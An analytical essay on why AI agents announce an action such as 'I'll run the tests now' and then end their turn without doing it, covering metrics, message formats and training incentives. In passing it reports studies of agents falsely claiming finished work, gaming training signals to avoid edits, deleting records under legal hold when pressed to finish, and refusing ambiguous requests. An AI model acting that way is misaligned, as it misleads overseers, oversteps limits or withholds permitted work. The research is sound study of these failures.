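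Suppose a company runs 100 long tasks, each with one user request. The agent takes 20,000 steps in total and makes 5,000 announcements. Twenty turns end on an unperformed announcement, and the agent performs all the other actions it announced. The company could report any of these figures:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Turns cut short | 20 of 100 | 20% |
| Steps that end a turn this way | 20 of 20,000 | 0.1% |
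| Announcements not performed | 20 of 5,000 | 0.4% |
| Follow-through rate | 4,980 of 5,000 | 99.6% |

One job in five stopped before it was finished, even though the follow-through rate was 99.6%. The share of turns cut short is the figure that matters most to a customer who runs jobs unattended. But it depends heavily on how long the jobs are, so it is a poor way to compare a model used for quick questions with one used for day-long coding tasks.

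The follow-through rate has a different weakness, because it depends on how often the agent announces its actions. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.1 by default writes fewer updates for the user than Fable 5 during long runs of tool calls. Anthropic also notes in its general guide that Fable 5.2 may make its first call without announcing it. If the agent in the example made only 2,500 announcements and still failed to act on 20 of them, its follow-through rate would fall to 99.2%, even though the same number of jobs had stopped.

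Logs can also omit announcements. Between tool calls, Fable 5.1 writes short notes about what it has found and what it is doing next. These notes come back in a separate part of the response, which Anthropic says is empty unless the developer changes a display setting. A team that counts announcements in its logs may therefore miss many that the agent carried out, but still see any in the final message. If the logs in the example kept only 1,000 of the 5,000 announcements, including all 20 failures, the follow-through rate would appear to be 98%.

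The rate per step avoids both problems, since it doesn't depend on the length of the job or the number of announcements. But it requires a log of every step, including those with no text.

### How a small rate adds up

Let *p* be the chance that any one step ends the turn on an unperformed announcement, and suppose that this chance is the same at every step and independent of what happened before. A task that needs *n* steps gets through all of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that the agent cuts it short is therefore:

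1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At *p* = 0.1%, a 200-step task has a chance of 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%, of stopping early. At 0.5%, the chance is about 63%. These values of *p* are hypothetical, chosen to show how the length of a task matters:

| Chance per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 18.1% | 63.2% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 22.2% | 63.3% | 99.3% |

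A fault that a chat user might see once in a hundred requests can therefore stop most very long jobs. To keep the risk of a stop in a 200-step task below 1%, *p* must be at most about 1 in 20,000. The fault does less harm if a user is present to restart the agent. At 0.1% per step, the user would have to type "continue" about once in every five 200-step runs on average, and at 0.5%, about once per run.

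Better models can make the problem more visible, because people give them longer tasks. Osmani writes that early testers had Opus 5.5 run coding tasks for hours with little oversight. Suppose a new model halves the chance of this failure at each step, from 0.1% to 0.05%, and users move from 200-step tasks to 1,000-step tasks. The share of tasks cut short would rise from 18% to 39%.

Real steps aren't independent, and some tasks are probably much more likely than others to trigger the failure. Suppose one run in ten has a 1% chance of stopping at each step and the other nine have no chance. The average chance at the start is still 0.1%, but only about 9% of 200-step runs would stop early, because the failures are concentrated in a few runs. The 18% figure is a useful illustration, but not a reliable forecast for a particular agent.

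### Whether the risk rises during a session

Anthropic describes the failure in Fable 5 as occurring deep in long sessions. Reports would cluster there even if the risk per step were constant, because long sessions contain most of the steps. The pattern alone therefore doesn't show that a long history makes each step riskier.

If 900 tasks need 10 steps each, 100 need 200 steps each, and an agent has the same 0.1% risk of stopping early at every step, then on average about 9 of the short tasks and 18 of the long ones would stop early. The long tasks would account for two-thirds of the failures despite being a tenth of the tasks. About 95% of the failures in long tasks would happen after step 10, because 95% of the steps do. People may also be more likely to complain about an agent that stops three hours into a job than about one that stops after a few seconds.

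Anthropic may have better data behind its description, and there is reason to suspect that session length matters. Anthropic writes that in very long sessions, Fable 5 can suggest starting a new session or cut its own work short, most often when the harness shows it a countdown of remaining tokens. Anthropic also warns that a model may try to wrap up as it approaches its context limit, the maximum amount of text it can take in at once. These cases of early stopping need not involve an announcement, but they suggest that a model's tendency to end its turn can change with how much context it appears to have left.

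To find out whether the risk of an unperformed announcement rises, a researcher would have to include the runs that went well. For each range of steps, the calculation is:

> turns that ended on an unperformed announcement in that range ÷ all steps that agents took in that range

In the example with constant risk, steps 1 to 10 would produce about 10 failures in 10,000 steps, and later steps would produce about 17 in 17,000, which is the same rate. If the risk doubled after step 10, later steps would instead produce about 31 failures in 15,700 steps. Failure reports give the number of failures but not the number of steps, so readers can't tell from them alone whether the risk rose.

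Even in complete logs, a higher rate at later steps might reflect the kind of task rather than a rise in risk within each run, because long tasks tend to be harder and less closely supervised than short ones. The loss of vulnerable runs could also hide a real increase in risk within each run. In the example where only one run in ten is vulnerable, most of the vulnerable runs have stopped by step 200, so the average risk among the remaining runs has fallen from 0.1% to about 0.015%, although no individual run has become safer.

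Researchers could separate these effects by saving many points at which an agent had a tool call to make, then resuming from each one repeatedly, sometimes with the original history and sometimes with extra completed work added to it. This would vary the length of the history while keeping the pending action the same. The model and its effort setting would also have to stay fixed, since Fable 5.2 stops early more often at lower effort.

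Measuring rare failures requires large samples. It takes about 3,000 steps without a failure to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, so a test with no failures in 1,000 steps is not enough. An 80% chance of detecting an increase from 0.1% to 0.2%, at the usual 5% significance threshold, requires roughly 23,500 steps in each group, assuming independent steps. That is about 120 runs of 200 steps per group, which a model developer could easily collect.

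Labelling final messages would be manageable because each turn has only one. A program could select the turns that end with a statement about future action, and people could then remove the clarifying questions and requested plans. This would find messages like "I'll now run X," but it would miss an agent that announces a test run at step 40, never starts it, and ends the turn at step 60 with a summary of other work. Catching those cases takes the full labelling procedure described earlier.

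## Message format: how a progress note can end the turn

Counting these failures wouldn't explain them. One possible cause is the format of the conversations that models learn from. The argument has four steps:

1. Chat training shows the model assistant messages that finish and hand over to the user.
2. People often write "one moment" and then act out of the reader's view. The written record shows an announcement and then the end of a message, with no trace of the action.
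3. After an announcement, the model has to generate either a token that ends its output or the tokens that begin a tool call.
4. Some of the probability therefore goes to ending.

OpenAI has published enough about one of its formats to check the third step in detail. The first two steps rest partly on inference, and the fourth step is weaker than it appears.

### Where the choice falls

Software turns a list of messages into tokens using a chat template, a short program that adds special tokens to mark where each message starts, who wrote it and where it ends. The model also generates special tokens in its reply, and the server stops generation when certain ones appear.

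OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes Harmony, the format OpenAI used to train two open-weight models. Each Harmony message has a channel. Reasoning goes on `analysis`, tool calls and preambles go on `commentary`, and answers go on `final`.

In *Errors in chat template compared to spec*, a thread on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the user zhuexe posted a real output. The system prompt told the model to explain its plan before any tool call, and the question was about the weather in Tokyo. The table describes the special tokens in words.

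| What the model generated | Effect |
|---|---|
| Channel `analysis`, then reasoning about which tool to use | Hidden reasoning |
| End token | Closes the message; generation continues |
| Start token, "assistant", channel `commentary` | Opens a message to the user |
| "I will call the get_weather function…" | The announcement |
| End token | Closes the message; generation continues |
| Start token, "assistant", channel `commentary`, recipient `functions.get_weather` | Opens a tool call |
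| The input, with the location "Tokyo" | Completes the call |
| Call token | Stops generation so that the harness can run the tool |

The preamble and the tool call are separate messages, but the model could generate both in one response because Harmony has different tokens for closing a message and for finishing. OpenAI's source code for the format, *openai_harmony/encoding.rs* on docs.rs, defines a third closing token, the return token, which signals that the model is done.

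A model using this format can therefore announce an action and fail to perform it in several ways. It can write the announcement on the `final` channel, where messages close with the return token. It can use the `commentary` channel but end the message with the return token. Or it can close the announcement correctly and then open a `final` message instead of a tool call.

A return token straight after a preamble is probably the rarest of these. When OpenAI's software prepares a conversation for training, it writes the return token only if the last message is an assistant message on the `final` channel. Training data prepared this way would never contain a return token straight after a preamble. The published code doesn't establish that OpenAI prepared its own training data this way. If OpenAI did, the third step of the argument needs amending, because the decisive choice may come when the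 model picks a channel, before it writes the first word of the announcement.

Let *f* be the chance that the model puts an announcement on `final`, and let *g* be the chance that it follows a `commentary` announcement with a `final` message and no call. The chance that the announcement goes unperformed is then roughly:

*f* + (1 − *f*) × *g*

If *f* were 0.06% and *g* were 0.04%, the total would be about 0.1%. At that hypothetical rate, an agent that announces every step would stop early in 18% of 200-step tasks.

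Other formats put the text and the call in one message. *ChatML vs Harmony*, a blog post, compares Harmony with ChatML, the format of Alibaba's Qwen models. In ChatML, an assistant message contains both the reasoning and the reply, and closes with an end marker. A Qwen model writes its tool calls inside the same message, between their own tags. Immediately after the last word of an announcement, the model therefore generates either the opening tag of a call or the end marker. The end marker also stops generation, so the model can't finish a progress note as a separate message and then continue.

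Harmony at least lets the model learn different endings for notes and answers. Whether that makes the failure rarer depends on what the model was trained on.

### How far the argument goes

The first step is true of ordinary chat, but it leaves out much of an agent's training. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to mix reasoning, tool calls, messages to the user and final answers within one task. Their training presumably included many progress notes followed by a tool call.

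The second step is plausible, but the sources here don't document it. A help-desk transcript might show "One moment please" and then "Your drive is back," with no record of the repair in between. The model card describes the initial training data as trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. It doesn't give the share that is dialogue or the share that includes messages like "One moment please."

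The fourth step is true of almost any token, because a model assigns some probability to nearly every one, including those that would make its sentence nonsense. The argument explains real failures only if the probability of ending the turn is large enough to matter, which for a 200-step task means more than about 1 in 20,000 per step. Many applications also cut off unlikely tokens. A common setting samples only from the most likely tokens that together account for at least 95% of the probability. If the first token of a tool call has 96%, the model will never end its turn at that point.

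For a model to announce an action and then stop, ending the turn must be a fairly likely continuation. The wording of the announcement might make it so. "One moment please!" sounds like the close of a message, whereas "I'll check the drive:" does not. Anyone with an open-weight model could test this by comparing the probability of ending the turn after each version.

### OpenAI's warning about preambles

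The best practical evidence for the argument comes from OpenAI's advice about its Codex models, which it trains specifically for coding. In its September 2025 *GPT-5-Codex Prompting Guide*, Leo (2025) warned that GPT-5-Codex "does not emit preambles" and that asking for them would probably make it stop early. Leo told developers to delete any such request from their prompts. A separate summariser writes the updates that users see.

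OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* gives a broader warning. It tells developers adapting an existing harness to remove all requests for an upfront plan, preambles or other status updates, because these can make the model "stop abruptly" before the work is complete.

But the same guide later limits that advice to models before GPT-5.3-Codex. In those models, the system generates the updates, so developers can't control them through the prompt. From GPT-5.3-Codex onwards, the model writes its own updates and developers can ask for them. OpenAI tuned the model to send an update every one to three steps, and at least one in every six steps or ten tool calls. The broader warning may be left over from an earlier edition, since the guide's sample prompt began as the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max prompt.

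| Model | Who writes the updates | OpenAI's advice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | A separate summariser | Don't ask the model for preambles |
| Other Codex models before GPT-5.3-Codex | The system | Don't ask for plans or updates |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | The model | Ask if useful, but handle message labels correctly |
| GPT-5.4 | The model, when asked | Ask for a reason before each tool call; keep the labels |
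| GPT-5.5 | The model, when asked | Ask for a short note before long tasks; keep the labels |

The warning fits the chat-format argument well. If GPT-5-Codex rarely wrote to the user during training except to deliver its final answer, it would have learned that a message to the user is the last thing it writes. Prompting it to send a message halfway through a task would then make it more likely to end its turn there. OpenAI doesn't explain the cause, so this is an inference.

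OpenAI advises removing the request for updates because the request affects how often the model stops, which suggests that announcements are more than a symptom of stopping. If they were only a symptom, a model that was going to stop anyway might close with "Next, I'll update the tests", and removing the request would change that last sentence but not the number of stops.

Still, the guides attach no rates to the warning, and it covers early stopping in general, with or without an announcement.

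### A label for unfinished work

With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI added a field named `phase` to assistant messages in its Responses interface. Its value is `commentary` for an intermediate note, `final_answer` for the closing message, or null. OpenAI designed the field to prevent early stopping on longer tasks and "other misbehaviors."

The label affects the model through the conversation history, which the model receives again at every step. A developer can have OpenAI store the history, labels included, by sending the identifier of the previous response. But many harnesses store the messages and resend them, and a harness that saves only the author and text of each message will lose the label.

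OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* confirms that the model can interpret preambles as final answers if `phase` is missing. The guide says this happens only in a "small number" of long or tool-heavy workflows, and that OpenAI's servers may try to infer a missing label. Its sample history labels an assistant message that begins "I'll inspect the logs" as commentary and another that reports the cause of the fault as a final answer; without these labels, only the wording would distinguish the two.

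Harmony suggests why the wording might not be enough. In the gpt-oss thread, an OpenAI employee explained that only the model should generate the return token. When software puts an old answer back into the history, it replaces that token with the ordinary end token. Past preambles and past answers therefore end with the same token, and the channel distinguishes them. The values of `phase` closely match the names of Harmony's channels, so the field probably serves the same purpose in OpenAI's closed models.

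Suppose a harness drops the labels and the server treats every old progress note as a final answer. Notes like "I'll inspect the logs" then appear on the `final` channel in the model's history. If the model follows that pattern and puts its next note on `final` too, the turn will end, because messages on that channel normally close with the return token. The history also contains the tool calls that followed the earlier notes, which should encourage another call, but OpenAI's account implies that the missing labels sometimes cause the turn to end anyway.

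OpenAI's guidance on `phase` is stricter for some models than others. OpenAI describes correct handling of the field as required for GPT-5.3-Codex, with a risk of "significant performance degradation" otherwise. For GPT-5.4, the field is optional but highly recommended. *Upgrading to GPT-5.4*, OpenAI's checklist for moving existing software to that model, rules out a simple upgrade if a long-running agent would need code changes to preserve the field. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* repeats this rule, and *Create a model response*, OpenAI's interface reference, tells developers to resend `phase` on every assistant message.

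The *GPT-5.4 Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a company that resells access to many models, also links a dropped label to early stopping on longer tasks. This is weak corroboration, because OpenRouter may be repeating OpenAI's advice. The guide adds that a response in Chat Completions, OpenAI's older interface, can hold only one message per choice, so it can't carry a progress note and an answer with different labels.

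A lost label can't explain the case in which GPT-4.1 told a user it would repair the M drive, because OpenAI hadn't yet introduced the field. A lost label could still cause the problem in a new chat, because the harness resends messages from earlier steps of the same turn. The user whose GPT-5.5 agent updated a to-do list and then stopped could have had this problem if the editor dropped the labels, but it's unclear from the report whether it did.

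The field could also help diagnose why a turn ended. If a turn ends on "I'll now run the tests" with the label `final_answer`, the model labeled a progress note as its answer. If the label is `commentary`, the model marked the work as unfinished, so the stop needs another explanation.

### Two readings of the missing label

OpenAI's explanation is that the model stops because an unlabelled note resembles a finished answer. But a missing label also departs from the training format, and any departure might make a model perform worse. If that is the cause, labels are not special, and early stopping is just one of the ways a model fails when the format is unfamiliar.

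OpenAI's documentation gives some support to this more general reading. The model card calls proper use of Harmony "critical" to getting the best from the gpt-oss models. The GPT-5.3-Codex guide recommends a particular order for parallel tool calls and their results, and a particular way of truncating long results, because these match what the model saw in training.

A contributor to another thread, on OpenAI's Hugging Face page for gpt-oss-20b, measured the effect of a small mismatch. The standard template lists `commentary` as a valid channel even when a request contains no tools. The contributor removed that word and reran parts of a tool-calling benchmark with no tools defined in the request. Accuracy rose from 1.8% to 36.6% on simple Python tasks and from 0.2% to 14.6% on conversations with several turns. The only listed score that fell, from 99.9% to 93.8%, was on a test where the correct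 response is to make no call, so a model that returns nothing usable does well on it.

With `commentary` on the list, the model may have written its answers on that channel, where the server didn't return them as text. These large gains therefore may not show that the model had become worse at the tasks. The benchmark also didn't measure early stopping.

Removing the channel is not always right, either. The open-source server vLLM used to drop `commentary` from the list when a developer had defined no custom tools. *Fix Harmony preamble visibility in Responses API* (thepushkarp, 2026) reports that this prevented the model from writing preambles in sessions that had only built-in tools such as web search. The fix, which vLLM adopted in February 2026, keeps all three channels on the list. This is compatible with the earlier finding, which concerns requests with no tools.

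The vLLM fix also stopped the server from labeling preambles as hidden reasoning, which had kept users from seeing them. Similarly, the template that came with gpt-oss-120b wrongly treated any text before a tool call as reasoning when it rebuilt the history.

This mistake is useful for telling the two readings apart, because it changes the format without making a note look like an answer. A researcher could resume an agent from saved points, as in the test for session length, but vary the format of the history instead:

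| Change to the history | If notes resemble answers | If any departure does harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | Baseline | Baseline |
| Remove the labels from notes | More stops | More errors of all kinds |
| Label notes as final answers | Even more stops, or as many | More errors of all kinds |
| File notes as hidden reasoning | No extra stops | More errors of all kinds |
| Put tool results in an unfamiliar order | No extra stops | More errors of all kinds |

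The researcher would count early stops separately from malformed calls and poor choices of tool. The unfamiliar order would also have to reduce task success by about as much as removing the labels does. Otherwise, finding no extra stops might only mean that the new order was too mild a change. Both explanations could be partly right. If so, every change would add some stops, and mislabelled notes would add the most.

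With an open-weight model, the researcher could measure *f* directly instead of waiting for rare failures. Software could build each history token by token and read the probability that the model opens its next message on `final` instead of `commentary`. However, the results might not carry over to OpenAI's closed models, and zhuexe found that gpt-oss-120b seldom writes preambles unless the prompt asks for them.

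Either way, the researcher would have to exclude lost calls. In *Harmony Response Format sometimes outputted when using gpt-oss-120b as an Agent*, a thread on the forum for the LangChain agent framework, a developer described an agent that worked when a question needed a couple of tool calls but sometimes produced a raw call in Harmony's notation when a question needed about five or more. The harness treated this text as the final answer and ended the run. A test that needs only one call, such as a weather question, would miss this fault.

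### What a preamble is worth

According to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 guide, the model chooses and fills in its tool calls more accurately, and completes more tasks, when it explains each call before making it. This is a reason to keep asking for preambles even if they can end a turn.

A model generates its output in order, so the words of a preamble can influence the tool call after it. If the model has written that it will look up the weather in Tokyo, it becomes more likely to enter "Tokyo" in the call. This may help it avoid a mistake, just as saying an answer aloud first might help a person filling in a form.

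But a model that reasons before it answers may have done this already. In zhuexe's example, the model had chosen both the tool and the location in its hidden reasoning before it began the preamble. The benefit should be larger when the model has no hidden reasoning, which is GPT-5.4's default setting. OpenAI describes messages between tool calls as particularly useful when there is little reasoning.

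The GPT-5.5 guide makes a more modest case. It recommends a preamble because users notice how long they wait for the first visible text, and it says a preamble improves perceived speed "without changing the underlying task." One of its sample instructions tells the model to write to the user before it starts reasoning. A preamble written then can't draw on that reasoning, so its main value is to reassure the user.

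OpenAI's guides give no figures for the gain in accuracy or for the early stops. The balance also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose preambles prevent 10 wrong calls in every 1,000 steps. The agent can usually recover from a wrong call in its next step, so suppose that only one in 20 would have ruined the task. The preambles then save one task in every 2,000 steps. If they also add a 0.1% chance of stopping at each step, they cut short two tasks over the same 2,000 steps.

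The preambles would not be worth the two stops in an unattended run, but they probably would be if a user were there to type "continue" after each stop.

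## What training rewards when a model ends its turn

The message format lets a model end its turn after an announcement, and training determines how likely the model is to do so. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it in two more ways. In preference training, people or another model compare pairs of responses, and the developer makes responses like the preferred ones more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and the developer makes the outputs in high-scoring attempts more likely.

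An agent may take a hundred steps and get one score for all of them. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a set-up in which the reward comes only when the interaction ends. The penalty for announcing an action without performing it therefore depends on what the grader can see at the end.

### What the grader sees

Suppose an agent edits `auth.ts`, writes "I'll run the tests now," and ends its turn without running them.

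| What the grader sees | If the edit is wrong | If the edit is right |
|---|---|---|
| Final message only | Score depends on how the message reads | The same |
| End state, such as the changed files | Low score | Full score |
| Whole trajectory | Low score | Full score, unless the grader looks for the missing call |

A grader that reads only text can reward a model for describing work it has not done. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), during reinforcement learning, a model increasingly claimed that its answers met the grading criteria, even when the requested derivation was missing. The language model judge could still give these answers high scores. These were false claims about finished work rather than announcements of future actions.

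A grader that checks the end state avoids this problem but ignores what the agent told the user. *EnvOpt* (2026) gives an example in which an agent made the same mistake in two attempts to deliver audio clips, and the tool rejected the delivery each time. The agent admitted the failure in one attempt and claimed that the clips had arrived in the other. It later delivered the clips properly in both attempts, and both earned full reward.

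Showing a grader the whole trajectory helps only if the grader compares what the model said with what it did. *Signed RL Environments* (2026) computes rewards from a record of what the agent's commands did and compares the agent's report on its tests with the recorded result. A similar rule could catch an announced test run that never happened, but it would have to be added.

### How stopping could pay

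The argument that training encourages early stops has three premises:

1. A cooperative closing message can score well with a grader who reads only text.
2. Further steps cost something and may go wrong.
3. Where training punishes overreach, pausing for the user's approval is safer than acting.

In an example with invented numbers, a model that ends its turn now scores 0.6 with a text-only grader. If it continues, it has a 70% chance of scoring 1 and otherwise scores 0, and the extra steps subtract 0.15. The expected score for continuing is therefore 0.7 − 0.15 = 0.55, slightly less than the score for stopping. If only the end state counts, stopping scores 0, so continuing is better.

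More generally, if stopping scores *s*, continuing succeeds with probability *p*, and the extra steps cost *c*, stopping pays when:

*s* > *p* − *c*

Under these assumptions, continuing scores higher than stopping with a text-only grader only if the model's chance of success is above 75%. With an end-state grader the threshold drops to 15%, though stopping still scores higher on tasks where the chance of success is below that. The model doesn't have to calculate any of this, because training makes whichever behavior scored better more likely.

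Some developers penalize agents for long attempts, which supports the second premise. In *Arctic-SWE*, a guide to training coding agents, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that an attempt that ends after two steps incurs almost no length penalty, so it can outscore an honest failure that took a hundred. When they added length penalties to their training, average success on SWE-bench Verified fell from 51.9% to 45.4% or 42.6%, depending on the penalty. Success rose to 60.0% before collapsing. The collapse alone doesn't show that agents were quitting early.

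Penalizing tool calls carries a similar risk. In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model with a conventional efficiency reward, and partway through training it drifted towards making no tool calls. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong penalties early in training can teach a model to avoid tools.

Developers can penalize length without rewarding a model for quitting early. In *FrogNano* (2026), the penalty applies only to attempts that succeed, so an agent gains nothing by failing quickly. A reward for correctness alone can instead encourage extra calls, since another call might help and carries no penalty. Ye and colleagues examined 221 attempts by two untuned models at a set of long research tasks and found that 82.8% contained at least one call that the agent could have left out or merged with another.

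### An agent that learned not to edit

The most direct evidence for the incentive argument comes from Cursor, which trains its coding model, Composer, partly on real users' reactions. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that part of the reward depended on the edits the model made. Composer wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward.

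Cursor had also been discarding training examples that contained an invalid tool call. Composer learned to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of its training data. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

In both cases, a coding agent learned to avoid work because its reward made the work riskier than the alternative. Neither case involves an agent announcing an action without performing it. Saying "I'll make that edit now" and making no edit would have avoided the penalty for bad code in the same way as asking a question, but Jackson and colleagues don't report that Composer learned to do this.

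Evidence that safety training causes needless pauses is weaker. *Beyond Ideal Instruction* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with simulated users who were vague, impatient or inconsistent. Premature endings and partly completed tasks were among the main failures in the four models whose errors the paper analyses. The paper suggests that models refuse ambiguous requests "likely due to safety alignment penalties," but it doesn't compare models trained with and without such penalties, so this is conjecture.

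### Why announce anything?

The incentive argument better explains why a model ends its turn than why it announces an action it hasn't performed. If the model is going to stop anyway, a grader that sees only the text may well rate "The bug is fixed" higher than "I'll run the tests now."

Agents that stop early tend to claim they have finished. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 665 runs by seven models on research-engineering tasks with budgets of 2 to 12 hours. The agent chose to stop in 66% of the runs, typically after about a third of its time. In 86.7% of those stops, it claimed to have finished. Most of these stops don't look like cases where an agent announces an action and then ends its turn without performing it.

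The agents tended to stop just after submitting work for grading, whether or not the submission had improved their score. Comparable runs that kept going gained another 4.8 points out of 100 on average. Training in which submitting work ends the attempt could explain this pattern, but Zheng and colleagues didn't test that.

Agents may also stop early because they misjudge how much work remains. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) reports 14 runs in which an agent had earned at least 75% of the available reward and stopped before meeting the hidden test. This explanation fits poorly when an agent announces an action and doesn't perform it, because the agent has just named something it still has to do.

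### Telling the model that nobody is watching

Anthropic recommends a block of instructions to keep Fable 5.1 from stopping early. The first sentence tells the model that the user isn't watching, and Anthropic reports that this sentence "carries much of the effect."

This suggests that the model treats stopping as appropriate when a user is present. If the early stops were random, information about the user should have little effect on them. When a user is there, a pause does little harm and may prevent a mistake. Preference training on ordinary chat could teach this habit, but Anthropic doesn't explain where it came from.

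The finding has other possible explanations. The instructions also include a warning that asking "Want me to…?" will block the work, so the model may be following an implied instruction not to ask. Or the phrase "operating autonomously" may resemble prompts from the model's agent training and trigger the behaviour it learned there, regardless of what it has learned about absent users. Anthropic also reports one combined effect for announcements and permission questions, so the sentence might mostly prevent the questions and have little effect on the announcements.

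An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by telling the model in some runs that the user is away but will answer questions later, and in others that the user is watching but questions will block the work. It would have to count announcements and questions separately.

### Stopping when the tokens run down

Training may also help explain why the countdown makes Fable 5 more likely to cut its work short. Agents often train under limits on tokens, steps or time, and hitting a limit can lower an attempt's score. *FrogNano* gives an attempt 0.5 instead of 1 if it solves the task but hits a limit. In one version of Liu and colleagues' training, an attempt that ran out of steps or tokens scored zero. A model trained under such rules could learn to finish with what it has when a limit is near. Whether this happened with Fable 5 is a guess, because Anthropic hasn't described how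 it scored such attempts.

The model might also react to a countdown without any such training. People who mention a shrinking budget usually want others to use less, and a model could learn that from ordinary text. Anthropic advises developers to hide the count or, failing that, to tell the model it has "ample context remaining." If the reassurance works, that would suggest the apparent shortage affects the model's behaviour, but it wouldn't show whether the model learned its caution from penalties or from people's writing.

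Session length is a third possible cause, because countdowns matter most when the history is already long. A researcher could replay the same history with a high count, a low count and no count. If only the low count led to more stops, length alone couldn't be the cause.

Visible limits explain few of the stops Zheng and colleagues recorded. Only 3.4% of the agents' final messages mentioned time, and agents checked the clock in about 10% of runs.

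### Why outcome training leaves some failures

The main objection to the incentive argument is that much agent training scores outcomes. *MUA-RL* (2025), for example, gives an agent a reward of 1 if it fulfils the user's task and 0 otherwise. An agent that announces a necessary edit and stops should get 0, so enough training should remove the habit.

This mistake might survive training partly because it is rare. If a model makes it once in 20,000 steps and each attempt takes 50 steps, one attempt in 400 would contain it. Liu and colleagues trained one of their models on 43,520 attempts, which would include about 109 examples at that rate.

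The correction also gets weaker as the mistake gets rarer. In a simplified model with only two options, stopping and continuing, the average push away from stopping is proportional to:

*q*(1 − *q*) × (score for continuing − score for stopping)

Here *q* is the chance of stopping. The push at *q* = 0.1% is about one-ninetieth of the push at 10%. Outcome training can therefore quickly make a common fault rare without eliminating it, and the faults that remain may be enough to stop many long tasks.

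Training may leave some failures uncorrected. Liu and colleagues, like many developers, have the model attempt each task several times and compare each attempt's score with the group's average. If every attempt fails, every score equals the average, and the model learns nothing from the group. Early in one of their runs, 35% of attempts were in groups where every attempt failed. Training would not have penalized an agent in one of those groups for announcing an action and ending its turn without performing it.

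The training harness can also hide the mistake. Liu and colleagues examined what four public training frameworks do when they find no tool call in a response:

- **Prime-RL and slime** end the attempt and grade the code as it stands. An agent that has already fixed the bug can announce a test run, stop and still earn full reward.
- **SkyRL and miles** send the model a message about the format and let it continue. If the agent then makes the call and completes the task, the attempt succeeds.

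SkyRL also trains on the response it rejected. If the attempt succeeds, a rejected response that only announced an action is rewarded too, and the model becomes more likely to write another one. Liu and colleagues tested malformed calls, not announcements, but a response with no call would be treated the same way. A simulated user who answers "go ahead" could similarly allow an attempt to succeed after an announcement.

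When a model ends its turn without a valid action, a training harness can continue the episode without rewarding the lapse. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), the environment prompts the agent for a valid action, but also deducts one of its 20 steps and records a penalty.

The mix of training data may matter as well. A model can learn from chats to stop after a text-only message and from agent tasks to keep calling tools, then face a situation that resembles both. Liu and colleagues' harness rejects any response with prose between the reasoning and the tool call, so a model trained only that way would never be rewarded for a preamble followed by a call. The same gap in training might explain OpenAI's warning about preambles in GPT-5-Codex. It is unknown how OpenAI and Anthropic balance these kinds of data or whether their harnesses continue automatically.

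### When the agent should stop

A model that never pauses causes different problems. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 occasionally takes actions nobody requested, such as drafting an email or making backup branches of code. Anthropic also warns that its fix for early stopping in Fable 5.1 can make the model less likely to ask about ambiguous requests.

In *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent can finish a task only by breaking a rule. In one task, the agent had to bring a store of records under a size limit, but removing every record it was allowed to delete still left the store too large. The remaining records were under a legal hold. The agent could always stop and report the problem.

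In some runs, the harness sent the agent a message not to leave the task unfinished and repeated it, up to six times, whenever the agent tried to stop before reaching the goal. Across four models, this raised the share of runs with a violation from 29.2% to 58.3%. In the one commercial model, it rose from zero to 27.1%.

The violation rate also depended on the user's involvement. Under the same pressure to finish, the three open-weight models committed violations in 65.3% of runs when a simulated user said "I trust you" and in 41.7% when the user asked the agent to justify its last action. When an agent works unattended, the user is normally absent or trusting.

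These results don't show that Anthropic's instructions would do the same harm. Lee and colleagues' message contained no exceptions, whereas Anthropic tells the model to stop before destructive actions and for real changes of scope. OpenAI gives similar advice for GPT-6.2, adding that the model should stop when something concrete blocks it or the user has a decision to make. At such a point, Anthropic wants Fable 5 to ask and end the turn "rather than ending on a promise."

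Outcome rewards don't necessarily teach a model to recognise these points. *Bench2Robust* (2026) withholds the completion reward from agents that give up on solvable tasks, but doesn't reward agents for correctly giving up on impossible ones. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found that outcome training hadn't taught a search agent to stop when it judged its own results useless.

If a developer used Lee and colleagues' record-store task for training and scored only whether the store was under its limit, deleting the protected records would earn a reward of 1. Stopping to report the conflict would earn 0, the same as writing "I'll clear the remaining records now" and doing nothing.

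## Knowing that a tool is needed and calling it

A third possible explanation for unperformed announcements is that the model's internal computation registers that a task needs a tool, but this doesn't lead to a call. Researchers call this a knowing-doing gap. If so, "I'll run the tests now" reflects the registered need, while something else determines whether the model calls the tool.

Such a gap would show where the failure occurs but not why. The message format or the training rewards could be weakening the link between recognizing that a tool is needed and calling it, so the three explanations can all be partly true. Experiments have found such gaps in many models, mostly on short, self-contained tasks, but have not tested for one right after a model writes that it will act.

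### What a linear probe can show

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. In Llama-3.1-8B, each list has 4,096 numbers. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these lists. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

P(tool needed) = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*)

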